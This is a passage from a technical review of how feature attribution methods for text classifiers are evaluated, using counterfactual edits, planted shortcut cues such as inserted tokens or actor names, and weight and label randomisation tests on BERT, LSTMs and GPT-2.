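Here $z_t$ is the test example, $x_i$ is a training text, $y_i$ is its label and $I$ is the influence. Finally, the method collects the top token from each influential text and counts which tokens recur. An ordinary heatmap can highlight only words in the test text, whereas this method can reveal a pattern that the test text lacks. The counts need correcting for frequency, since a full stop will recur in almost any set of texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat the recurring tokens as candidates and recommend confirming them by altering texts and rerunning the model.

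### A case of weak agreement

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared attributions with lexical cues and found little agreement. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a language model's internal values, to identify the relation between two names in a text, such as "child" or "crosses". It chose among 16 relations after seeing five examples of each. Because the probe is linear, its preference for the predicted relation can be split among the input tokens:

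$$s_j = \sum_m \Delta w_m\, c_{m,j}$$

Here $c_{m,j}$ is how much token j contributes to internal value m, and $\Delta w_m$ is the probe's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations.

Popovič and Färber compared these attribution scores with TF-IDF, which is high for words that are typical of one relation's examples and rare elsewhere. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115 across four language models, but 47.5% to 49.1% of the positive attribution mass fell on words that TF-IDF linked to the predicted relation. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the errors had both a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half the positive mass on such words. They conclude that lexical cues may contribute to the probe's predictions but don't primarily drive them.

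Their conclusion is plausible, but a low correlation over all tokens is weak evidence for it. If a probe relied on the single word "bridge" and the other 40 scores were noise, the correlation would also be low. The mass figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because 48% is unremarkable if about half the tokens have a positive lexical score. As Popovič and Färber point out, the scores explain the probe, not the language model.

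### Confirming reliance with an edit

An association in the data doesn't show that a trained classifier relies on it. Models trained on SNLI hypotheses alone do better than chance, so the hypotheses must contain cues to the label. But a model trained on both premises and hypotheses may not use those cues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing the premise with one from another example. The correct label is then almost always "neutral", so a classifier that still predicts "contradiction" is probably not using the premise. They found that reliance on the hypothesis alone varied between datasets, and that some models did not use cues present in their training data.

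In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) apply the same reasoning to specific cues. A language model proposed 625 surface patterns in MNLI and wrote each as a short program that can check any text for the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty programs, tested the rest for association with a label, repeated the test on held-out data and kept ten. They measured association by the odds ratio, the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

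For each cue, one language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another checked the result. The measure of reliance is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\big]$$

A cue counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points and the fall is significant at the 1% level. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and each model's results were the same across three training runs. Six of the ten cues are shown below, with shifts in percentage points that appear to be BERT's.

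| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
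| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ranking cues by odds ratio would have put first the one cue that neither model was shown to use. This doesn't establish that the cue is unused. Its shift of −7.4 points is larger than the −6.8 that counted as reliance in another row, and it missed the 1% threshold only because 27 pairs are too few. Ravuru and Srivastava think the cue is probably unused, but they put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at 34%. About 120 pairs would give an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

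Sample size may have affected the other verdicts too, because rare cues are hard to confirm as well as to detect. All six cues used by both models had at least 93 pairs, while the three used only by BERT had between 47 and 78. The models differ most convincingly on the cue with 78 pairs, where RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed (p = 0.91).

The edits can also make the results misleading. A reviewer who checked 50 of the MNLI edits found that five had changed the correct label, usually by weakening the claim, as when "never" became "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 70 points each time, the average would fall by 7 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. RoBERTa's near-zero result for one cue suggests that this didn't happen on that scale for every cue. Edits also often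 removed several cues at once, so each shift is an upper limit on one cue's effect. A useful control would be to rewrite the same texts to a similar extent while leaving the cue in place.

### What meaning-preserving edits test

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on sentiment, using one BERT model for SST-2 and one for a dataset of longer film reviews. The cues were groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent", or "worst" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test 5 cues on SST-2 and 8 on the longer reviews. By the same standard, the models used none of them, and the average shifts were only −0.26 and −0.67 points.

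The edits have to preserve the label, so a positive review must stay positive. Replacing "excellent" with "first-rate" removes the word but keeps the praise, and a good classifier should make the same prediction. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on that exact wording, but it may still use "excellent" when the word is present, so "excellent" can have a high attribution score.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should reverse it. The analyst needs both for "excellent". Replacing it with "first-rate" should leave the prediction unchanged, and replacing it with "dreadful" should reverse it. Replacing "spielberg" with another director's name is an invariance test, and a large shift in the prediction would be evidence of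 a spurious cue.

Another experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava suggests that the sentiment model depends on the information these words carry. When they erased the directions associated with the eight cues from the model's internal vectors, accuracy on the longer reviews fell from 92% to 72%. Erasing whole directions is much cruder than changing a word, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model relies on any particular word.

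The edit test shows whether a classifier relies on a word, but not whether the word is spurious. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, removing religious terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 percentage points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. BERT relied on both, but the religious terms are spurious because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic, as an insult often does.

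## Planting a known cue to test the attribution method

An analyst can't grade an attribution method on a naturally occurring word such as "spielberg", because nobody knows in advance how much the classifier relies on it. The analyst can instead plant a cue by adding a token to some of the training texts so that its presence determines the label. After training a classifier and verifying that it uses the token, the analyst checks whether the attribution method ranks the token first.

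### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues worked out this test in detail for text classifiers. They planted three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** #0 makes the label 0 and #1 makes it 1, whatever the rest of the text says.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 fixes the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

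The two-token cues imitate natural ones such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone reveals nothing.

To make a synthetic example, they took a real text, inserted the cue at random positions and set the label to match. "He #0 likes playing" would be labelled negative despite its positive wording. The synthetic examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also made decoys by inserting one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the model would learn that one token isn't enough to determine the label.

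They used three datasets: SST2, which has short sentences from film reviews; IMDB, which has film reviews about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on each of the nine combinations of dataset and cue.

Two accuracy checks verify that a model uses the cue. Both use test texts that all contain the cue, which sets each label at random. The label therefore contradicts the original text about half the time, so a model that ignored the cue couldn't reach 100%. Models trained with the cue should score close to 100%, and the lowest results were 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. Models trained only on the original data should score 50%, and all of them did. Training with the cue lowered accuracy on the unmodified test sets by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models had still learned the ordinary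 task.

Precision is the share of the cue's k tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set D:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)\big|$$

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other cues. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list you have to go, on average, to find every cue token. A perfect mean rank equals k.

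### Precision on BERT

These are the precision results for BERT. "Context" stands for token in context and "pair" for ordered pair.

| Method | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
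| Gradient, mean (logits) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient, mean (probabilities) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK], logits | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
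| Integrated gradients, [MASK], probabilities | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD], logits | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| LIME, [UNK], 100 altered texts | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME, [UNK], 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
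| LIME, [MASK], 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The integrated-gradients rows with [MASK] use 1,000 steps. Using only 100 steps gave almost the same precision, except for token in context with probabilities.

The gradient norms clearly performed best, while the mean of the same gradients did badly. This may be mostly because of the mean's sign. Its precision was a little under one half, and its average rank for the single token in SST2 was 12, about the middle of a short text. We would expect both figures if the cue token's mean was usually the largest in absolute value but was almost as likely to be negative as positive. Ranking by absolute value might therefore have fixed the problem.

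Gradient times input and zero-baseline integrated gradients have identical precision in all nine columns, as expected from the layer-normalisation argument. Their results differ on the LSTM, which has no layer normalisation.

LIME found single-token cues almost perfectly when given enough altered texts, but it often missed part of a two-token cue. It usually did better with [UNK] than with [MASK] as the replacement. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning had exposed the model to [UNK] but not to [MASK].

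### The reversal on LSTMs

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM:

| LSTM | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

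On BERT, the gradient norm did better than gradient times input in all nine columns. On the LSTM, it did worse in seven, tied in one and did better in one. Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip past layers, make its gradients less noisy.

An attribution method can beat random scores on precision but have a worse mean rank. For token in context on IMDB, gradient times input had a precision of 0.35 on the LSTM, compared with 0.01 for random scores, but its mean rank was 212, compared with 161 for random scores (lower is better). It often ranked one cue token at the top and the other near the bottom, perhaps because the lower one had a large negative score.

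Every result comes from one trained model and one run. The gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is too large and consistent to be luck, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.77 could easily disappear with another seed.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple token combination determines BERT's label, but it isn't necessarily the best method for ordinary reviews. In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's ablation test on SST2, it did much worse than leave-one-out, though they used RoBERTa rather than BERT. The L2 norm doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a label, but this matters less with a planted cue, which overrides everything else, than in an ordinary review.

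### An earlier test with "dragon" and "lizard"

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had run a similar test with much worse results. They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training examples. The planted word got the highest score only 12.1% of the time with BERT's gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

Bastings and colleagues attribute these results to Pezeshkpour and colleagues' choice to average over embedding dimensions. This is probably part of the explanation, but when Bastings and colleagues averaged gradients themselves, they still found the single token in SST2 at least 41% of the time, more than three times as often. Another difference is that "dragon" and "lizard" are real words with pretrained embeddings, whereas #0 and #1 were new to the model.

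### Whether unfamiliar tokens make the test too easy

A method that simply gives unfamiliar tokens high scores would also rank #0 and #1 first. This concern is an inference from the test's design, not a published finding, but it has a plausible mechanism. New embeddings often start as small random numbers. With a common default standard deviation of 0.02, a vector of 768 numbers has a length of about 0.55, well below the average even for BERT's most common words. Layer normalisation gives shorter vectors larger gradients, so the gradient norm may be higher for new tokens from the start. Position and segment embeddings dilute this effect, and training changes the new vectors, so the effect's final size is unknown.

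The decoys address only part of the concern. They discourage the model from reacting to any lone special token, but the single-token cue had none. More importantly, Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on texts where the planted tokens were the cue, so a method that favoured unfamiliar tokens would have been right every time.

The LSTM results are some evidence against a general bias towards new tokens. If the gradient norm always had this bias, it would have identified both tokens of each pair, but its precision was only slightly above one half. The LSTM has no layer normalisation at its input, though, so these results don't rule out the bias in BERT.

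A neutral token can show whether a method responds to the cue or only to novelty. The analyst adds another new token, #2, as often as the cue tokens and with the same kind of starting embedding, but equally often in both classes. The test texts then contain both #2 and a single-token cue. A faithful method should rank the cue first and #2 among the ordinary words, whereas a method that responds only to novelty would rank each first about half the time. The analyst should also delete #2 to check that the prediction doesn't change.

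The analyst can also plant existing words, from rare to very common, and see whether precision falls. Bastings and colleagues allow existing words if no training text contradicts the cue. The analyst would also have to measure how much the model relies on each word, because this may vary with frequency too. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) planted trigger words in prompts and found that rare words lowered the accuracy of OPT, a family of language models, slightly more than common ones did.

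### Common words as cues

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted a cue in some of the most common words in English. They also removed the original link between text and label. For two classes, they kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy of any model that ignores the cue to

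$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With r = 0.5, a model that ignores the cue can reach at most 50% accuracy, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using it. But this setting makes the task less realistic than that of Bastings and colleagues, because the model has nothing else to learn.

In one test, beer reviews were given random labels, then every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, an enrichment ratio of only 1.09.

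In two other datasets, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. In the other half, all the articles were replaced with the same randomly chosen word. These uninformative articles serve the same purpose for common words as #2 would for new ones. The table gives average shares of attention over 11 training runs, with shares of words in brackets.

| Location of the cue | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
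|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | – | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

When the cue was in the second half, the uninformative articles received slightly more attention than the informative ones. An LSTM's vector for each word contains information from neighbouring words, so the model may have picked up the cue from the word next to an article. If so, the attention weights would accurately show which positions the model used but would be misleading about which words it relied on.

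The share of attention on informative articles also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points when the cue was in the first half. The first model trained on this dataset focused its attention almost perfectly on the informative articles, but the pattern didn't hold in the other runs. A planted-cue test based on one run can therefore be badly misleading, at least for attention.

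Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before explaining a real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the planned attribution method finds it.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested gradient methods on BERT with common words as cues. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, changing words such as "she" and "her", and trained BERT to identify the version. They measured the share of attribution on the changed words. Integrated gradients did better than the seven other methods, including the plain gradient, for every version of BERT.

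That differs from the ranking of Bastings and colleagues. The frequency of the cue may be one reason, but the two studies also used different measures and settings. Wilming and colleagues graded the scores against the data, not against the model's verified behaviour. In one example sentence, gradient times input gave a high score to the name "Bella", which can't reveal the label because it appears in all three versions. BERT may still have responded to the name because of associations from pretraining, in which case the high score would be faithful.

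### Cues the analyst doesn't know about

In all these tests, the researchers knew which tokens to look for, but a developer looking for shortcuts usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation with images. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

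They counted a model as reliant if adding the cue changed more than 85% of its other predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue. They then measured how similar pairs of attribution maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag:

| Measure | Maps compared | Hand X-rays: gradient | Hand X-rays: integrated gradients | Dogs: gradient | Dogs: integrated gradients |
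|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Reliant model on an image with the tag; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal models on an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal models on an image with the tag | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model on an image with the tag; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

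The false alarms are the most worrying result. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the reliant model's did (0.76 against 0.71), so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue when the image lacks it. The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret than their conclusion suggests. A low value means the two models' maps differ, which could in principle alert a developer. But the maps of two normal models trained with different seeds might differ just as much, so the measure needs that comparison as a baseline.

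They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that classifies dog breeds. For the model that relied on the planted cue, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Telling people about possible cues didn't change either median. People clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, only when they knew about the possible cues and had an explanation that measured the model's sensitivity to named concepts.

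A smaller study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggests that unknown cues are hard to find in text too. Nine graduate students looked for planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews that BERT had misclassified, and could test their guesses on the model. They identified 31.6% of the cues with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a method that highlights words in influential training texts.

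The false-alarm measure also suggests an easy control for text. An analyst can insert #0 into test texts and compute attributions for a classifier that never saw it in training. Bastings and colleagues had already trained such classifiers for their accuracy check. If the gradient norm ranks #0 first for that classifier too, its 0.99 precision is much less impressive. A random embedding might actually affect the prediction, so the analyst should also measure the effect of deleting #0.

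Attribution scores can favour particular tokens even when the data contain no cue. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on random sequences of full stops and commas with random labels. Integrated gradients ranked full stops highest more often than commas.

### Actor names and head-based attribution

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) made the planted cue more like a realistic shortcut. They arbitrarily chose two actors and inserted one's name into positive film reviews and the other's into negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a decoder language model, to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

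The cue worked even when it was rare. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, these were the accuracies:

| Review | Original name | Name linked to the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

The average drop was 33 points. When the names were in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified almost every review that contained the wrong name.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers. When they replaced a random name with a planted one, these heads attended to it more and pushed the output towards its label. This led them to head-based token attribution, which splits what such heads contribute among the input tokens:

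$$s_i = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} A^{(l,h)}_{T,i}\; \text{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1} W^{(l,h)}_{VO}\big)$$

The method has three steps:

1. Find the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output at the last position, T, changes the difference between the "A" and "B" logits by more than a threshold.
2. For each of these heads, multiply token i's vector from the previous layer by the matrix $W_{VO}$ to get the vector that the head would pass on, and compute that vector's effect on the logit difference, LD.
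3. Multiply this effect by the attention weight $A_{T,i}$ from the last position to token i, and add up the results over the heads.

This resembles the weighted-vector score of Kobayashi and colleagues, but it measures how far a vector separates the two labels instead of its length. It requires only one run of the model and no gradients.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared attribution methods by inserting either a planted name or a random name of the same gender and token length into 1,000 positive reviews. Head-based attribution and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. Head-based attribution also had the widest gap between the average scores for the two kinds, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to set a threshold. They didn't test the gradient norm, the best method for BERT.

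The random names make this a better-controlled test than one with #0 and #1. Fine-tuning had made the planted name familiar, so a method biased towards unfamiliar names would have tended to select the wrong one.

Switching off the selected heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is further evidence that these heads carry the cue. The remaining drop was 11 points for negative reviews with the positive name and less than 1 point for positive reviews with the negative name.

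However, Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after seeing how GPT-2 processes these same cues, so the test favours it. The method also depends on vectors from deep in the network, which already contain earlier context. In a review rated "4/10", for example, it gave "10" a higher score than "4", because the rating is complete only at that point. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a final full stop could also get a high score merely because information from the whole sentence has accumulated there.

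### Larger language models

Models much larger than GPT-2 can pick up a cue from the prompt without any training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, a trigger in one of the prompt's examples lowered accuracy more than a trigger in half of them. An analyst who plants a cue in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model relies on it more when more examples contain it, and has to measure the effect at each setting.

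Researchers have also used known answers to test methods that trace a language model's output to its training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts that were absent from pretraining, so the correct answer is the set of documents that define each fact. Some of its datasets add distractors that mimic the wording of the query. Token-attribution tests on language-model classifiers could similarly add neutral tokens that resemble the cue, to catch methods that respond to a cue's appearance rather than its effect.

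## Randomising weights, seeds and labels

A randomisation test destroys what the classifier learned and checks whether the attribution scores change, whereas a planted-cue test gives the classifier something known to learn. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests for image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the weight test among its metrics.

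### The weight test

For a BERT classifier, the cascading version of the test runs as follows:

1. Compute the scores for a fixed set of texts with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the classification layer with random values and recompute the scores for the same texts and classes.
3. Reset the top encoder layer as well, then the next one down, and so on to the embeddings.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the scores are to the original ones.
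5. Repeat with other random values.

Adebayo and colleagues also reset one layer at a time while keeping the rest trained, to see which layers the scores depend on. They measured similarity with rank correlation, on both signed and absolute scores, and with two measures of visual structure that have no counterpart in text. Text studies have used cosine similarity or the overlap between the highest-scoring tokens instead.

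The choice of measure can decide the result, as an invented example with four tokens shows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After the reset | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −1 for signed scores and 0.8 for absolute values. Both sets have the same top two tokens by absolute value, but their top two by signed score do not overlap.

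The same thing happened with images. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible in the map of a partly random network. The plain gradient changed substantially on every measure. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients in the backward pass, hardly changed even when every layer was random.

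The average signed correlation can also be zero even though a pattern survived the reset. If a reset reverses every sign in half the runs and changes nothing in the other half, the correlations are −1 and 1, which average to 0, although the ranking by absolute value never changed. It's safer to report the spread of the correlations as well as their average.

### Text compared with images

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascading test on BERT fine-tuned on SST2, with ten random resets per layer. For integrated gradients, median cosine similarity and median rank correlation with the original scores were both close to zero. They concluded that attributions are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images.

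That conclusion depends on the measure. Their image maps kept much of their structural similarity after the resets, but the signed rank correlation of those maps dropped to about zero after the first reset, as it did for text. Signed rank correlation was the only measure they applied to both text and images.

The rank correlations were more spread out for text than for images. Short texts would produce this by chance, because the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of n scores has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1). This is about 0.4 for [CLS] and the six words of the example "it is such a fantastic movie", but below 0.01 for tens of thousands of pixels. Reversals of whole maps would also widen the spread, so a median near zero is weaker evidence of change than it looks.

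### Two trained models as a yardstick

To judge how much scores should change after a reset, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, also measured how much scores differ between two properly trained models. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller distilled version of each on four datasets: financial headlines, SST2, IMDB and short biographies labelled by profession.

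For each of the 16 combinations, they compared a trained classifier with two others. The first was trained on the same data with the same settings, but its classification head (the layers on top of the encoder) started from different random values. The second was a copy of the trained classifier with its head reset and not retrained.

They measured the overlap between the top 25% of tokens in each model, A and B:

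$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

These are the averages, in per cent. The last column counts the combinations in which the two overlaps were within 10 points of each other.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset head | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
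| Shapley values | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

Two unrelated rankings would also overlap a little. If each model selects a share q of the tokens at random, they have a share q² in common and select 2q − q² between them, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

If the models share a quarter of their top tokens (q = 0.25), the overlap is 1/7, or about 14%. An overlap of 29% means they share about 45% of their top tokens, and an overlap of 68% means they share about 81%.

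Resetting the head changed the gradient's top tokens no more than retraining from a different start did. In a headline about a fall in Nokia's shares, the gradient selected the same eight tokens for the trained classifier and the one with the reset head, including "down", a comma and a full stop. It would have highlighted "down" whether or not the head had learned anything, even though the word looks like a sensible reason for a negative label.

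The average for Shapley values includes one outlier of 85%, for RoBERTa on IMDB, where the reset classifier's prediction almost never changed no matter which tokens were removed. Without this outlier, the average is 25%.

### Why resetting the head is a weak test

Zafar and colleagues left the encoder unchanged, and the encoder holds nearly everything a text classifier has learned. SST2 has about equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so a model with no information about sentiment would be right about 50% of the time. In their results, the BERT classifier with a reset head was right 21% of the time. Swapping its two labels would raise that to 79%, not far below the trained classifier's 87%. The reset head was still separating positive from negative sentences, but with the labels reversed.

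The comparison also includes only texts for which both models predict the same class. For BERT on SST2, both models can be right on at most 21% of the sentences and both wrong on at most 13%, so the overlap is measured on at most about a third of the sentences.

The chain rule suggests why the gradient norm barely reacted. Let v be the vector of length d that the encoder passes to the head, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to v, and let $M_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to token i's embedding. Then

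$$\nabla_{x_i} f = M_i^{\top} g$$

and if g points in a random direction, the expected squared length of this gradient is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{d}\, \lVert M_i \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert M_i \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M_i$. Only g depends on the head. If the encoder's output is very sensitive to a token, that token will tend to have a large gradient norm under almost any head. A high overlap is therefore what we should expect even if the gradients are computed perfectly.

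Shapley values have signs, and a new head can reverse them, which helps to explain why those rankings changed so much more. For every gradient method, Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which is never negative, because the dot product with the embedding usually did worse in their ablation tests. The difference between 50% and 29% is therefore partly due to comparing unsigned scores with signed ones.

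More thorough resets remove more of the possible explanations for a pattern. The sequence below is a suggestion based on this argument, not an established protocol.

| What the analyst resets | What the classifier keeps |
|---|---|
| Head | Everything the encoder learned |
| Head, with the encoder returned to its pretrained weights | Pretraining, but nothing from the labelled data |
| Everything except the input embeddings | Word vectors, including any link between length and frequency |
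| Everything | The architecture, the tokeniser and the text |

If "spielberg" loses its high enrichment ratio only when the embeddings are reset, the ratio probably came from the pretrained word vector, not from film reviews.

### Same predictions, different scores

The two trained models in each pair gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of the texts, but their top tokens overlapped by only 56% on average for integrated gradients. For one positive review where both models gave the same prediction, the overlap for the gradient was 20%. One model's top tokens included "substance" and "coloring", while the other's included "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly".

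Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as a cause. If a review contains two compliments, one model may rely on the first and the other on the second:

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = x_2$$

If two compliments always occur together, a model that uses only the first makes the same predictions as a model that uses only the second. A faithful attribution method gives all the credit to the compliment each model uses, so its scores correctly differ between the models.

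Lin and colleagues give a bound that shows how such differences arise with perturbation methods. Let ε be the largest difference between two models' outputs on realistic texts, Q the probability that a text with tokens removed is still realistic, and B a limit on the size of the outputs. When the method keeps the tokens in S and replaces the rest,

$$|f_1(x_S) - f_2(x_S)| \leq \varepsilon\, Q + 2B(1 - Q)$$

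B is 1 for probabilities, so with ε = 0.02 and Q = 0.9, the outputs can differ by up to 0.218. If the replacement always produces unrealistic text, Q is 0 and the bound allows any difference. Real pairs of models don't even have a small ε, since they disagree completely on some texts.

A developer debugging one classifier needs only the scores for that classifier's weights, but a researcher who wants to say which words indicate positive sentiment in film reviews should average the scores over several training seeds and report the spread.

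### Ablation on an untrained model

Zafar and colleagues also measured the flip share, replacing tokens with [UNK]. These are the percentages for BERT on SST2, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Trained | Reset head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 50 | 42 |
| SmoothGrad | 46 | 41 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 |
| Shapley values | 22 | 26 |
| Random | 61 | 49 |

All four methods beat the random ranking even on the classifier with a reset head. The gradient's advantage was 11 points on the trained model and 7 on the reset one, so most of it didn't depend on a trained head. The advantage of integrated gradients fell further, from 23 points to 6.

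On the reset models, Shapley values beat the random ranking in all 16 combinations, though only by one point for RoBERTa on IMDB. The gradient methods sometimes didn't beat it. For BERT on IMDB, for example, integrated gradients needed 49% of the tokens, while the random ranking needed 42%.

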